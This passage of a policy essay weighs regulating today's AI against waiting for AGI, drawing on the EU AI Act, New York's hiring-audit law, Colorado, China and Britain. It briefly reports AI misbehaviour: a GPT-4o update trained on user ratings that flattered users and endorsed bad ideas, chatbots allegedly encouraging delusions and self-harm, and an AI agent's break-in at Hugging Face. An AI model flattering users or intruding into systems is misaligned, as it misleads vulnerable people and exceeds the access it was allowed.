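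Another gap is that, in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a year without disaster is equally reassuring however capable the technology has become. But years of harmless chatbots are little evidence about the safety of a later system that can do things no chatbot could. If the danger begins only above some level of capability, people could become steadily more confident until the year the technology reaches it. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model allows for this, since people in it learn from scale as well as from time, and the regulator can keep limits tight for levels nobody has tried.

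Finally, a legislature can pass a smaller law while it waits to decide on a full rule. *The value of waiting in lawmaking* includes an extension in which a law can produce information once it is in force. Suppose that in the opening example 60% of the harm would be locked in before the legislature learned the truth. Waiting would cost 13 and acting now would cost 10, so it should act. But if a small reporting law that cost 1 revealed trouble early enough to cut the locked-in share to 20%, passing that law and waiting would cost 6 in total.

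## The case for regulating the systems in use now

People who want rules for today's software think governments already know enough about its harms to act, so waiting has little option value. Their argument has three premises:

1. AI systems in use now do serious harm.
2. The harm depends mainly on how people use a system, and much less on how general the system is.
3. Existing law fails to prevent or compensate part of the harm.

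If all three premises are true, waiting for AGI delays a remedy for a reason that has little to do with the harm. A job applicant whom a program unfairly rejects is harmed whether or not the program can do other tasks. The argument also requires that new rules reduce the harm at an acceptable cost, a premise its supporters often leave unstated. Only the record of such laws can test this premise.

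The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, made this case in its 2025 report *Artificial Power*. Its researchers describe AGI as a promise so large that it ends every other argument, since any present harm looks small beside it. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna go further in *The AI Con* (2025), where they treat predictions of AI doom and paradise as two versions of the same hype. Bender also co-wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots," a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models. When thousands of people called for a pause on large AI experiments in 2023, she and her co-authors replied that AI was already causing harm because of companies' decisions, and asked for rules on transparency and accountability. Civil rights groups such as the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law have backed the AI Civil Rights Act, a bill that would require independent auditors to check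 high-stakes algorithms for discrimination before and after deployment.

Many opponents of new rules accept premise 2, as the American Action Forum did in its argument against rules for narrow AI. The two sides disagree about premise 3, and whether a system is general doesn't matter to either.

Forecasts of AGI also do little to settle whether to regulate AI now. In 2018, Cato Unbound's *AI May Teach Us Many Lessons… When It Arrives* argued that general intelligence was so distant that it was far too soon to form policy on AI. Ryan Calo, a law professor writing in the same issue, thought the questions a genuine AI might pose were at least a century away, but concluded that people should examine the decisions algorithms were already making.

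### A health score, a benefits office and a chatbot

The best-documented case of a biased narrow system is a program that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the program's use at a large academic hospital. The hospital gave the researchers the program's inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records, which outsiders rarely get. It automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3% for enrollment and asked doctors to consider anyone else above the 55th percentile.

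Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients enrolled between 2013 and 2015 and found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cutoff for automatic enrollment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The program used predicted health care costs as a measure of need, but Americans spend less on caring for Black patients than for equally sick White patients. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

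*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the study covered one algorithm at one medical center, but the manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients nationwide and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. The study shows that the program passed over sicker people, but it does not show how many of them got worse or died as a result.

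A risk model was one part of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. It often made parents repay all the benefits they had received over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, and many fell deep into debt. From 2013, the self-learning model scored applications, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated a lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor, and that officials who reviewed a flagged application got no explanation of its score. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

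It is hard to know how much of this damage to blame on the model. Officials and judges interpreted Dutch benefits law as requiring full repayment, and investigators also targeted groups of families without using software. An audit might have caught the model's use of citizenship, but it would not have stopped the tax authority from ruining a family over a missing signature.

Chatbots have caused different harms. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew it within days. It later said that it had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, that the results of its usual tests had looked good, and that none of the tests it required before release had measured flattery.

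The effect of such behavior on individual users is more contested. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide that same month after long conversations with ChatGPT. According to his parents' lawsuit, OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, but nothing ended the conversations. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven "AI Delusional Disorder" Cases* (2025) describes seven more cases, which two groups of plaintiffs' lawyers filed in November 2025. Some are on behalf of people who died by suicide, and others are on behalf of people who say the chatbot drew them into delusions that led to debt or involuntary commitment.

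None of these cases shows how common the harm is. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many of them would have been in crisis without it, and it may have helped some. But with so many vulnerable users, even a small flaw in how a chatbot responds can do a lot of damage.

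These cases support Premise 2 fairly well, since the health score and the benefits model each did one thing and ChatGPT does thousands. Generality still affects the kind of harm, because a teenager can befriend a chatbot but not a risk score. That is a reason to write different rules for chatbots, but not to wait for AGI before writing them.

### Whether existing law is enough

EPIC, a privacy group, correctly states in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* that "no law has an AI exemption." Federal law already prohibited racial discrimination in health programs that took federal money when hospitals were using the biased health score. But a patient who never learned that a program had scored her could not complain about it, and the hospitals did not know the score was biased. There was no routine way to discover a violation, and Obermeyer and his colleagues found this one because a hospital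 let them examine the score.

The federal government later wrote a rule against discrimination by clinical decision tools and required compliance by May 2025, more than five years after the study. In *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination compliance in the affordable care act*, La Cava, Cohen and Aysola (2025) warn that political uncertainty about enforcement makes it hard for hospitals to plan. The National Health Law Program notes in *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* that many tools used in health care fall outside the rule's definition.

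The rule also, oddly, bases the duty to search on a tool's inputs. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to find tools that use inputs such as race, sex, age or disability. The program in the 2019 study did not use race, so this duty would have covered it only because it used age and sex. A developer could remove those two inputs without removing the racial bias, and hospitals would then have no duty to look for the tool, though the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

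Patients may also be refused insurance coverage without knowing that AI played a part. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* reports that AI helps insurers decide which treatments to cover, often without any human involvement.

The use of existing law against chatbots has been more visible. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. The main accusation, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), is that the company advertised ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful, especially to children. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted with violence and suicide or failed to discourage them. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without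 proper consent.

The states did not need an AI law to bring these cases. They rely mainly on consumer protection statutes, and Montana also uses its privacy law. Iowa added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, and the complaints cite the company's own admissions about the Hugging Face break-in. If Iowa's claim succeeds, existing law could cover some of what a company does before it releases a model. These cases considerably strengthen the argument that existing law is flexible enough.

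The timing is much less encouraging. In December 2025, attorneys general from several states sent OpenAI and other companies a letter warning them about chatbots, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025). Kentucky then sued Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, in what Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls the first state action against an AI chatbot. On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that the state's complaint cites Raine's death, which happened almost fourteen months before the suit. The other eight states followed in October.

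Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that every incident in the states' complaints may predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The courts may therefore spend years deciding whether a product that OpenAI has already replaced was safe. The states doubt that the new version is any safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of its protections did not work as intended.

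Enforcement also depends on who holds office and how many lawyers they have. Iowa's chief deputy attorney general, Steven Blankinship, recommended a private firm in a letter to help investigate OpenAI and proposed paying it a contingent fee, a share of whatever the state recovers. When Texas sued OpenAI on October 23, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) noted that the company competes with Elon Musk, who was backing Attorney General Paxton's campaign for the US Senate. Neither fact makes the lawsuits wrong, but people in a state whose attorney general has less ambition or a smaller budget may get less protection from the same kind of law.

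### Rules in advance and lawsuits afterwards

The economist Steven Shavell set out the standard comparison between lawsuits and safety rules made in advance in a 1984 article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*. Lawsuits work better when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, because a company that expects to pay for harm will use what it knows to prevent it. Lawsuits also save money, since courts only get involved when something goes wrong. Rules work better when a company could not pay for all the harm it might do or would probably escape being sued.

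Shavell's comparison favors advance rules for the health score. The patients did not know they had a claim, and the manufacturer seems not to have known about the bias until outsiders found it, so the threat of a lawsuit gave it little reason to look. The comparison is closer for the chatbot. OpenAI knows far more about ChatGPT than any state does, it can probably afford to compensate individual families, and those families have lawyers. People who lose money to bad tax advice, which the states also mention, are much less likely to sue.

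Lawsuits also have an advantage when harms are hard to foresee. A legislator writing a chatbot law in 2022 would probably have worried about misinformation, and might never have thought of a model that harms people by agreeing with them too much. Lawyers can also demand internal documents once a case is under way. Lawsuits can change behavior long before a verdict. Bloomberg Government reported in May 2026 that some chatbot companies had begun changing their practices to prepare for possible investigations.

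A lawsuit binds only the company that loses or settles. In August 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. Its new safety measures did not apply to its competitors, and it quickly urged them to adopt similar ones. OpenAI has made a similar appeal. Its spokesperson told Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, that it wants policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company." This position suits OpenAI as a defendant, but it is also a good argument for legislation, because a company that spends money on safety under a court order is at a disadvantage against competitors that nobody has sued.

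Judges can also end up making policy that legislatures have avoided. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want courts to order changes to how ChatGPT operates. Some of their demands would restrict the development of self-improving AI unless OpenAI can show that it is aligned with human values. A state judge in Iowa or Idaho is an odd choice to decide that, and judges in different states might decide it differently. Relying on existing law may therefore not produce the light regulation that some of its supporters want.

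The Dutch scandal shows that lawsuits can fail even when victims know exactly who harmed them. Parents challenged the tax authority's repayment demands for years, but the country's highest administrative court upheld the authority's all-or-nothing approach as lawful until 2019.

Some harms suit neither risk rules nor lawsuits. Abiri (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Media*, argues that chatbots continue what search engines and social media started, by weakening trusted sources and surrounding people with views they already hold. Risk rules concentrate on harms that officials can measure, and no single plaintiff can show that a chatbot damaged public debate. Abiri would borrow ideas from social media policy, including more competition and a legal duty on platforms to protect their users' interests. He worries that if governments treat generative AI as wholly new, they will repeat the delay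 that left social media unregulated for decades.

A legislature can combine approaches. The most useful advance rule for the health score would have been a small one requiring whoever sold or used it to compare its scores with patients' actual health and publish the results by race. Discrimination law could have dealt with much of the remaining problem. For chatbots, a duty to test for known dangers and keep the results would leave companies free to design their products and give courts evidence to examine later. Existing law prohibits much of what AI does wrong but rarely requires anyone to check for it, and the evidence for premise 3 is strongest on this point.

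### Regulating narrow AI as practice

Another argument for acting now is that governments need the practice. Even someone who cares only about AGI might want an agency to regulate hiring software and chatbots first, because the agency would gain trained staff, records of accidents and methods for testing AI. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark made the related proposal that governments measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society, partly to build up the expertise and equipment needed for later policy.

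One objection is that methods built for narrow systems may not work on general ones. Obermeyer's team could compare one score with one outcome, but a general-purpose model has no single task to measure its errors against. An agency that had spent ten years checking loan programs for bias might be very good at that but not know how to tell whether a model could hack a power grid, and it might even be overconfident.

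Governments can also gain expertise by hiring people who already have it. Britain set up what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023, largely by hiring researchers from AI companies and universities, and within about a year the institute was testing leading models before their release. This weakens the argument that governments need to regulate current systems to train their staff, at least for a country that can attract and pay such researchers.

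Some lessons from one system still apply to another. The health program predicted cost because cost was easy to measure, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on thumbs-up ratings because it had plenty of them. Both developers used a convenient substitute for what they wanted and got a system that optimized for the substitute at the expense of the real goal. An inspector who had seen the first case would know to look for the same problem in the second, even though the statistical test from the health study would be useless on a chatbot.

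The argument that regulating now gives governments practice is probably strongest for legal powers and reporting systems. A government can hire a researcher in a few months, but it needs a law before it can demand a company's records, and companies may then dispute what that law means. The states suing OpenAI had to draw on what the company disclosed about the Hugging Face break-in. A reporting duty that already covered ordinary chatbots would have given officials an established way to get such information and some experience of what companies leave out.

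### Whether talk of future AI distracts from present harms

People who worry about present harms often object to talk of future ones. In 2023 *Nature* ran an editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." *Big bang, low bar* discusses the editorial at length. Hanna and Bender made the same complaint that year in *Scientific American*, arguing that speculation about extinction drew attention away from demonstrated harms and served technology companies' interests. If they are right, some proposals to restrict superintelligence could make it harder to regulate hiring software.

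Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this claim. They ran three survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. They randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines with short introductions about extinction and other catastrophes, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes and, in the later studies, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

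People who read about catastrophe became more convinced that AI could cause one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third, but they did not consistently become less worried about immediate harms. In every group of the third and largest study, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

One result did suggest distraction. In the second study, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The effect did not appear in the third study, which had 4,800 participants. This is decent evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias.

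The experiments are weaker evidence about politics. The participants were paid volunteers on a survey website who answered immediately after reading, so the experiments cannot show what years of coverage would do. More importantly, someone filling in a survey can give every risk a high rating, while legislatures, newspapers and charities have limited staff and time and must choose which risks to work on. Hanna and Bender's complaint is largely about how powerful people use their attention, which these experiments did not measure.

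Recent policy gives some evidence against a simple version of the complaint that talk of extinction displaces rules on present harms. President Biden issued his executive order on AI in October 2023, when warnings about extinction were getting enormous attention. The order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, but it also told agencies to address discrimination in housing and public benefits. The EU likewise kept its rules for high-risk uses when it later added rules for general-purpose models. Nobody can know whether the rules on present harms would have been stronger if fewer people had been talking about extinction.

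Even campaigners worried about future AI may have a practical reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for campaign and policy groups, tested messages on the public and found that concern rose when the messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health. They argue that years of warnings about extinction have not produced a lasting public movement.

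## What happened where governments legislated early and where they waited

People who favor waiting claim that early rules regulate the wrong things and are then hard to remove. Several governments have written early rules for AI, while Britain has mostly waited, so there is some evidence to test the claim. Most of it comes from the European Union's AI Act, which both sides cite.

### A law organized by use

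The EU started in 2018, when it invited 52 academics, computer scientists and lawyers to a Brussels hotel to advise it on AI. Deccan Herald's *How nations are losing a global race to tackle AI's harms* reports that policymakers decided in 2020 to regulate how people used AI and mostly leave the underlying technology alone, because they thought only the uses could be good or bad. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal aimed to deal with the risks of "certain uses" of AI, according to its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021).

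Under the proposal, a system's legal duties depended mainly on what its maker intended it for. The Commission wanted to ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments. A system was high-risk if it was a safety component of a product that already needed an outside inspection, or if its use appeared on a list that included hiring, school admissions and law enforcement. The maker of a high-risk system would have to control its risks, check its training data and keep records before selling it. For chatbots, the main requirement was that users be told they were talking to a machine, and nearly all other systems had no new requirements.

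The Commission expected technology to change. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) notes that the Commission reserved the right to adjust the list of high-risk uses. Adjusting the list would have worked well if the next important development had been another use, such as software that prices life insurance, which was not on the 2021 list, but it didn't help with a model that had no particular intended use.

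Margrethe Vestager, who led the EU's digital policy, called the EU's plan to regulate AI "future-proof." The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who advised the Commission, had sent 20 pages of comments on a draft. He warned that most AI systems were not on the high-risk list and would therefore be exempt from the rules.

Leaving out general systems was defensible at the time. In *Regulating Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, Mahler (2022) observed that the proposed Act directly regulated only specific types of narrow AI. He thought governments should prioritize existing narrow systems because nobody knew whether AGI was feasible. But like the American Action Forum in 2019, the drafters had no category for a system that was neither narrow nor AGI.

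### General-purpose models arrive during the negotiations

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, nineteen months after the proposal. It surprised the EU less than is usually claimed. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), members of the European Parliament had been arguing about general-purpose AI since the summer of 2022. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position six days after ChatGPT came out, too soon for it to have been a response.

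*Council of EU* (2022), a press release, summarizes the member states' position, which would have applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. A later measure would have specified how, after a consultation and a study of the likely effects. The member states had therefore noticed that general-purpose systems lacked rules before chatbots were widely known, but they did not yet know what those rules should be.

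In March 2023 the European Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed classifying systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a conservative member, objected that this "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all." He had a point. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) explains that general-purpose AI is hard to place in any of the Act's risk classes because, by definition, it has no single specific purpose.

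The European Parliament added separate duties for foundation models to its draft of the EU's AI Act in June 2023. France, Germany and Italy opposed strict rules that autumn because they feared the rules would hurt their own start-ups. Negotiators reached a deal on December 8 after a 36-hour session, and the Act entered into force on August 1, 2024.

The final Act has a chapter on general-purpose models, most of which has applied since August 2, 2025. Makers of these models must document them, with some exceptions for open-source models, and makers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce the dangers. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) explains that systemic risk depends on whether a model matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models. This standard rises as the field advances, so legislators do not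 have to predict the next product. The Commission could not fine these companies until August 2026, so it is too early to judge whether the chapter works.

The Berkman Klein Center (2023), a research center at Harvard, called the omission of general-purpose AI "a significant hole" in the first draft and thought it fortunate that the EU's long procedure gave lawmakers time to fill it. If they had finished in eighteen months, they would have passed a law with no rules written for the most important AI products of the decade. This is decent evidence that early rules can miss important technologies, but the gap did not make the rest of the draft useless. For example, an employer who builds a hiring filter on a language model is still using AI for hiring, which was on the 2021 list.

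The EU added the new chapter after its rules for particular uses missed general models, but the chapter seems to leave out a specialized model that could be dangerous. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) examines whether the EU could require the makers of ESM3, a model that designs proteins, to restrict access to it, since such a model might make it easier to develop biological weapons. It seems the EU could not, because the Act's wording is ambiguous about whether a biology model is general enough, and the Commission's non-binding guidelines interpret it narrowly.

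### Why the high-risk duties slipped

The rules for high-risk systems, the oldest part of the plan, still do not apply. They were due on August 2, 2026, for listed uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the first date to December 2, 2027, and the second to August 2, 2028. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the regulation took effect on July 27, six days before the first deadline.

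The main reason was that the technical standards were late. The Act sets broad requirements, such as that a system must be suitably accurate, and leaves the details to harmonised standards, in which engineers set out how to measure such things. A company that follows these standards can presume it complies with the law. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023. The bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. Many national governments were also late setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

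This does not mean that lawmakers had classed the wrong uses as high-risk. Hiring software was in that category in the 2021 draft and still is. But the same regulation did correct some mistakes in the Act's categories, so it helps to separate the changes by cause.

| Change to the plan | Main cause |
|---|---|
| New chapter for general-purpose models (agreed 2023) | Wrong categories: the draft sorted AI by purpose, and these models have no single purpose |
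| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material (2026) | Wrong categories: the original bans did not cover a use that later spread |
| Narrower definition of "safety component" (2026) | Wrong categories: the old definition could include features that only add convenience |
| AI in machinery moved mainly to the EU's machinery law (2026) | Overlap with another law |
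| Weaker duty to train staff about AI (2026) | Cost, especially for small firms |
| High-risk duties postponed (2026) | Late standards and late national authorities |

The Act's categories mistakenly covered some harmless features and left out some harmful uses. But the postponement, by far the largest change, was mostly administrative. The standards were plausibly late because the Act was too ambitious, with one set of requirements for exam grading, border control and surgical robots. That would be an argument against broad laws at any date, but it is a poor argument for waiting. The standards bodies needed 41 months to produce one document, and they would probably have started later if the EU had passed the Act later.

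The chapter on general-purpose models, which lawmakers added last, took effect on time. It covers relatively few companies, the Commission enforces it alone, and companies can follow a code of practice instead of waiting for standards. The high-risk rules need authorities in 27 countries and technical standards for many kinds of product. Whether a rule took effect on time seems to have depended more on how much had to be set up first than on how early lawmakers proposed it.

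The Commission first proposed linking the new dates to the availability of standards, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates, according to ICTRecht's *The Digital Omnibus for AI is here*. Fixed dates give companies certainty, but the EU may face the same choice again in late 2027 if the standards still aren't ready.

Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* calls the changes more cosmetic than real and complains that Brussels has only given itself more time. The delay is arguably worse for people who want the rules. If a company lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can generally keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Each month of delay therefore lets more systems onto the market that may stay exempt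 for years, which locks in some of the harm, in the sense used in the economic models.

### New York City's missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144 covers one narrow use of AI, automated software that employers use to choose among job candidates. The city council passed it in 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. Employers must hire an independent auditor every year to check the software for racial and gender bias. They must also publish the results and tell applicants about the software. The law does not require them to stop using software that does badly in the audit.

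For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched, as a job applicant might, for the audit reports and notices that New York City's Local Law 144 requires from employers that use automated hiring tools. They checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. The city's rules cover only software that largely replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. A company whose recruiter glances at each score before deciding may conclude that it is exempt. Someone who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer uses no such software, uses exempt software or is ignoring the law.

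New York City did little to find out whether employers were breaking its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that a December 2025 review by the state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, called enforcement "ineffective." The comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city's consumer protection agency had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a vendor's guide for employers. The agency has since promised improvements.

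Even perfect compliance would not fix some problems. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, an account of the students' study, mentions a reporter who tried an AI interview app and scored 6 out of 9 for English competency after answering only in German. An audit that compares scores by race and sex could miss this kind of failure, because a program can work equally badly for every group.

New York City's law requiring employers to test hiring software for bias and publish the results produced very few published tests. It failed because employers could exempt themselves and the city barely checked, and knowing more about AGI would fix neither problem. Changes in technology were not the cause, since employers still screen applicants with software and the harm is still discrimination. But the result should also worry people who want to regulate current systems, because a duty to test and publish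 is one of the most modest rules they propose.

### Colorado's law that never started

Colorado's 2024 act was much broader. It covered AI that plays a substantial part in important decisions about people, including those on jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. Developers and the businesses using their software would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Businesses would also have had to assess the software's impact regularly, and people could have appealed unfavorable decisions.

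Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the state's AI bill in May 2024 but wrote to legislators about his reservations and urged them to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They could not agree on how to change it, and at a special session in August 2025 they postponed it to June 30, 2026. In May 2026, before the original duties had applied to anyone, they replaced it with the weaker law that Colorado has now, which is based mainly on notice.

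Nobody can therefore say whether the 2024 act would have reduced discrimination or driven businesses out of the state. The legislature left almost two years between passing the law and enforcing it so that companies could prepare, but the delay also gave opponents time to lobby and the federal government and xAI time to sue. Because the law hadn't taken effect, its supporters had no results to cite in its defense.

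Colorado is also a counterexample to the claim that early rules are hard to remove, since legislators removed this one quite easily. Removing it might have been harder if the law had been in force for ten years and compliance officers, auditors and civil rights groups had depended on it.

### China's short rules

China also acted early, but with short rules about particular technologies instead of one comprehensive law. The Cyberspace Administration of China, its internet regulator, issues these rules. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose videos for a feed, took effect in March 2022. On November 25, 2022, it published rules on "deep synthesis," its term for software that generates or alters text, images, audio and video. They required providers to label synthetic content that might mislead people.

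ChatGPT came out five days after China issued its deep synthesis rules. *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation* (Neuillé, 2025) calls the rules a striking example of a regulation going out of date quickly. Few people outside specialist circles used the term "deep synthesis," and the regulator had not anticipated how widely people would adopt generative AI. In May 2023 it adopted new measures that used the term "generative AI," and they took effect on August 15.

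Neuillé's example is weaker than it looks. The deep synthesis rules already covered software that writes text and answers questions, so a chatbot fell within their definition. The 2023 measures did not repeal those rules, and they require providers to label images and video according to them. The regulator also added duties that the first rules lacked, including some on training data. More detailed labeling rules took effect in September 2025. The first rules were incomplete and had an unfortunate name, but later rules built on them.

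These cases suggest that mistakes in a narrow rule are easier to correct. China took about six months to adopt a supplement to its deep synthesis rules. The EU took more than two and a half years to go from its first draft to a political agreement on general-purpose models, and then had to amend a law of 113 articles.

China's speed comes from features of its government that a democracy would not want to copy. A regulator there can issue binding rules without a vote in an elected legislature, and courts and newspapers have little power to challenge them. Many of the rules also serve censorship, and the 2023 measures require AI services to uphold "core socialist values." A faster procedure makes it easier to correct mistakes but also to impose bad rules. Democracies have some milder versions of this flexibility, such as letting an agency update technical details within limits the legislature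 sets.

### Britain waits

Britain chose to wait. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces the policy back to 2016, when a parliamentary committee worried about biased algorithms but wanted more study before any regulation. In 2018 a House of Lords committee judged that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality" and that existing rules were sufficient. In a July 2022 paper, the government told existing regulators to deal with AI in their own fields and to prefer guidance to new burdens. Like the EU's first draft, the paper aimed to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

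ChatGPT exposed the same gap in Britain's policy as in the EU's, since no existing regulator was responsible for general-purpose models. The British government responded by trying to learn more about the technology, and in 2023 it set up what is now the AI Security Institute and held the first international summit on AI safety.

In February 2024 the UK government published a policy paper setting out what might make it legislate. The paper distinguished three kinds of advanced AI: highly capable general-purpose AI, which could match or exceed the best models of the day across a wide variety of tasks; highly capable narrow AI, which had similar power within one field, such as biology; and AI agents, which could complete long tasks with many steps. The government expected every country to need binding rules eventually, but only "once understanding of risk has matured." Before legislating, it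 wanted evidence that existing safeguards were inadequate and that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

These were good categories. The second covers models like ESM3, which the EU's chapter on general-purpose models seems to miss, and the third describes the kind of system that later broke into Hugging Face in 2026. Britain published them before the AI Act entered into force, which supports the claim that people who wait can see more clearly. But Britain attached no duties to its categories, so a developer of a dangerous biology model had no more obligations under the British paper than under the EU's law.

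The condition for legislating was also vague, because the government named no test, date or official to decide when understanding had matured. A new government, elected in July 2024, had promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, which suggests it thought the time had come to legislate. It had not yet introduced them when Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025.

Britain's main achievement while waiting, as of late 2026, was the institute, which has given the government some of the best technical knowledge of AI of any state. However, the institute relies on companies' cooperation to test their models, and it cannot stop a release. In the meantime, Britain did legislate on some narrower harms, for instance by giving its communications regulator powers over online safety.

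In the economic models, waiting is worthwhile because the planner learns something and then acts on it. Britain seems to have learned but has not passed a law. The government may have reasonably judged that the risk was still low, it may have feared discouraging investment, or parliament may have been busy with other things. Ritchie and colleagues describe a government trying to balance growth against risk. These explanations are hard to tell apart from outside, which is a problem with any promise to regulate once the evidence is good enough.

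It is also hard to say what British companies gained. A London start-up that sells hiring software in Paris has to meet the EU's rules anyway, so lighter British rules help it mostly with customers in Britain.

### What a broad technology law can cost

The AI Act's high-risk duties have not taken effect, so nobody can yet measure what they cost in practice. The closest good evidence comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since May 2018.

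Rebecca Janssen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and found that a third of apps left and new arrivals fell by half. The fall in new apps is more serious than the departures because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so some of the missing apps would have been hits. The researchers used a model of the market to estimate that the law reduced the value consumers got from apps by about a third in the long run.

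Two other studies found smaller effects. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that just after the GDPR took effect, websites cut their use of outside companies for services such as advertising and visitor statistics by about 15%. The market for these services also became more concentrated, with Google gaining relative to its smaller rivals. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer et al., 2024) compared European firms with similar American ones. It found that the law led the European firms to store 26% less data, and estimated that it made data about 20% more expensive.

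These are large costs, and they support the worry that broad rules hurt small firms most. They transfer to AI law only in part.

The GDPR applies to almost anyone who handles Europeans' personal data, including a student whose flashlight app collects locations. The AI Act places its heavy duties on listed uses and a small number of models, and leaves most software alone. A start-up selling hiring or credit software would be more comparable to the app developer, and might face equally serious costs. For a company training a frontier model, an audit costs very little compared with the computing power.

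The app study also relies largely on timing, because Google's store is global and the researchers had no similar store unaffected by the law to compare it with. All three studies measure the law's downsides without putting a value on privacy. If some apps disappeared because they made their money by selling people's locations, that was an intended effect of the law.

The GDPR came late. It replaced a 1995 directive and arrived when the data industry was already huge. The studies therefore measure the harm done by a broad, late law. An early one might have done less harm, because developers could have designed their products around it from the start, or more, because it might have prevented useful products that nobody had imagined. The GDPR can't show which, so people who cite it against early AI rules are making a case against broad rules.

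### How much five governments can settle

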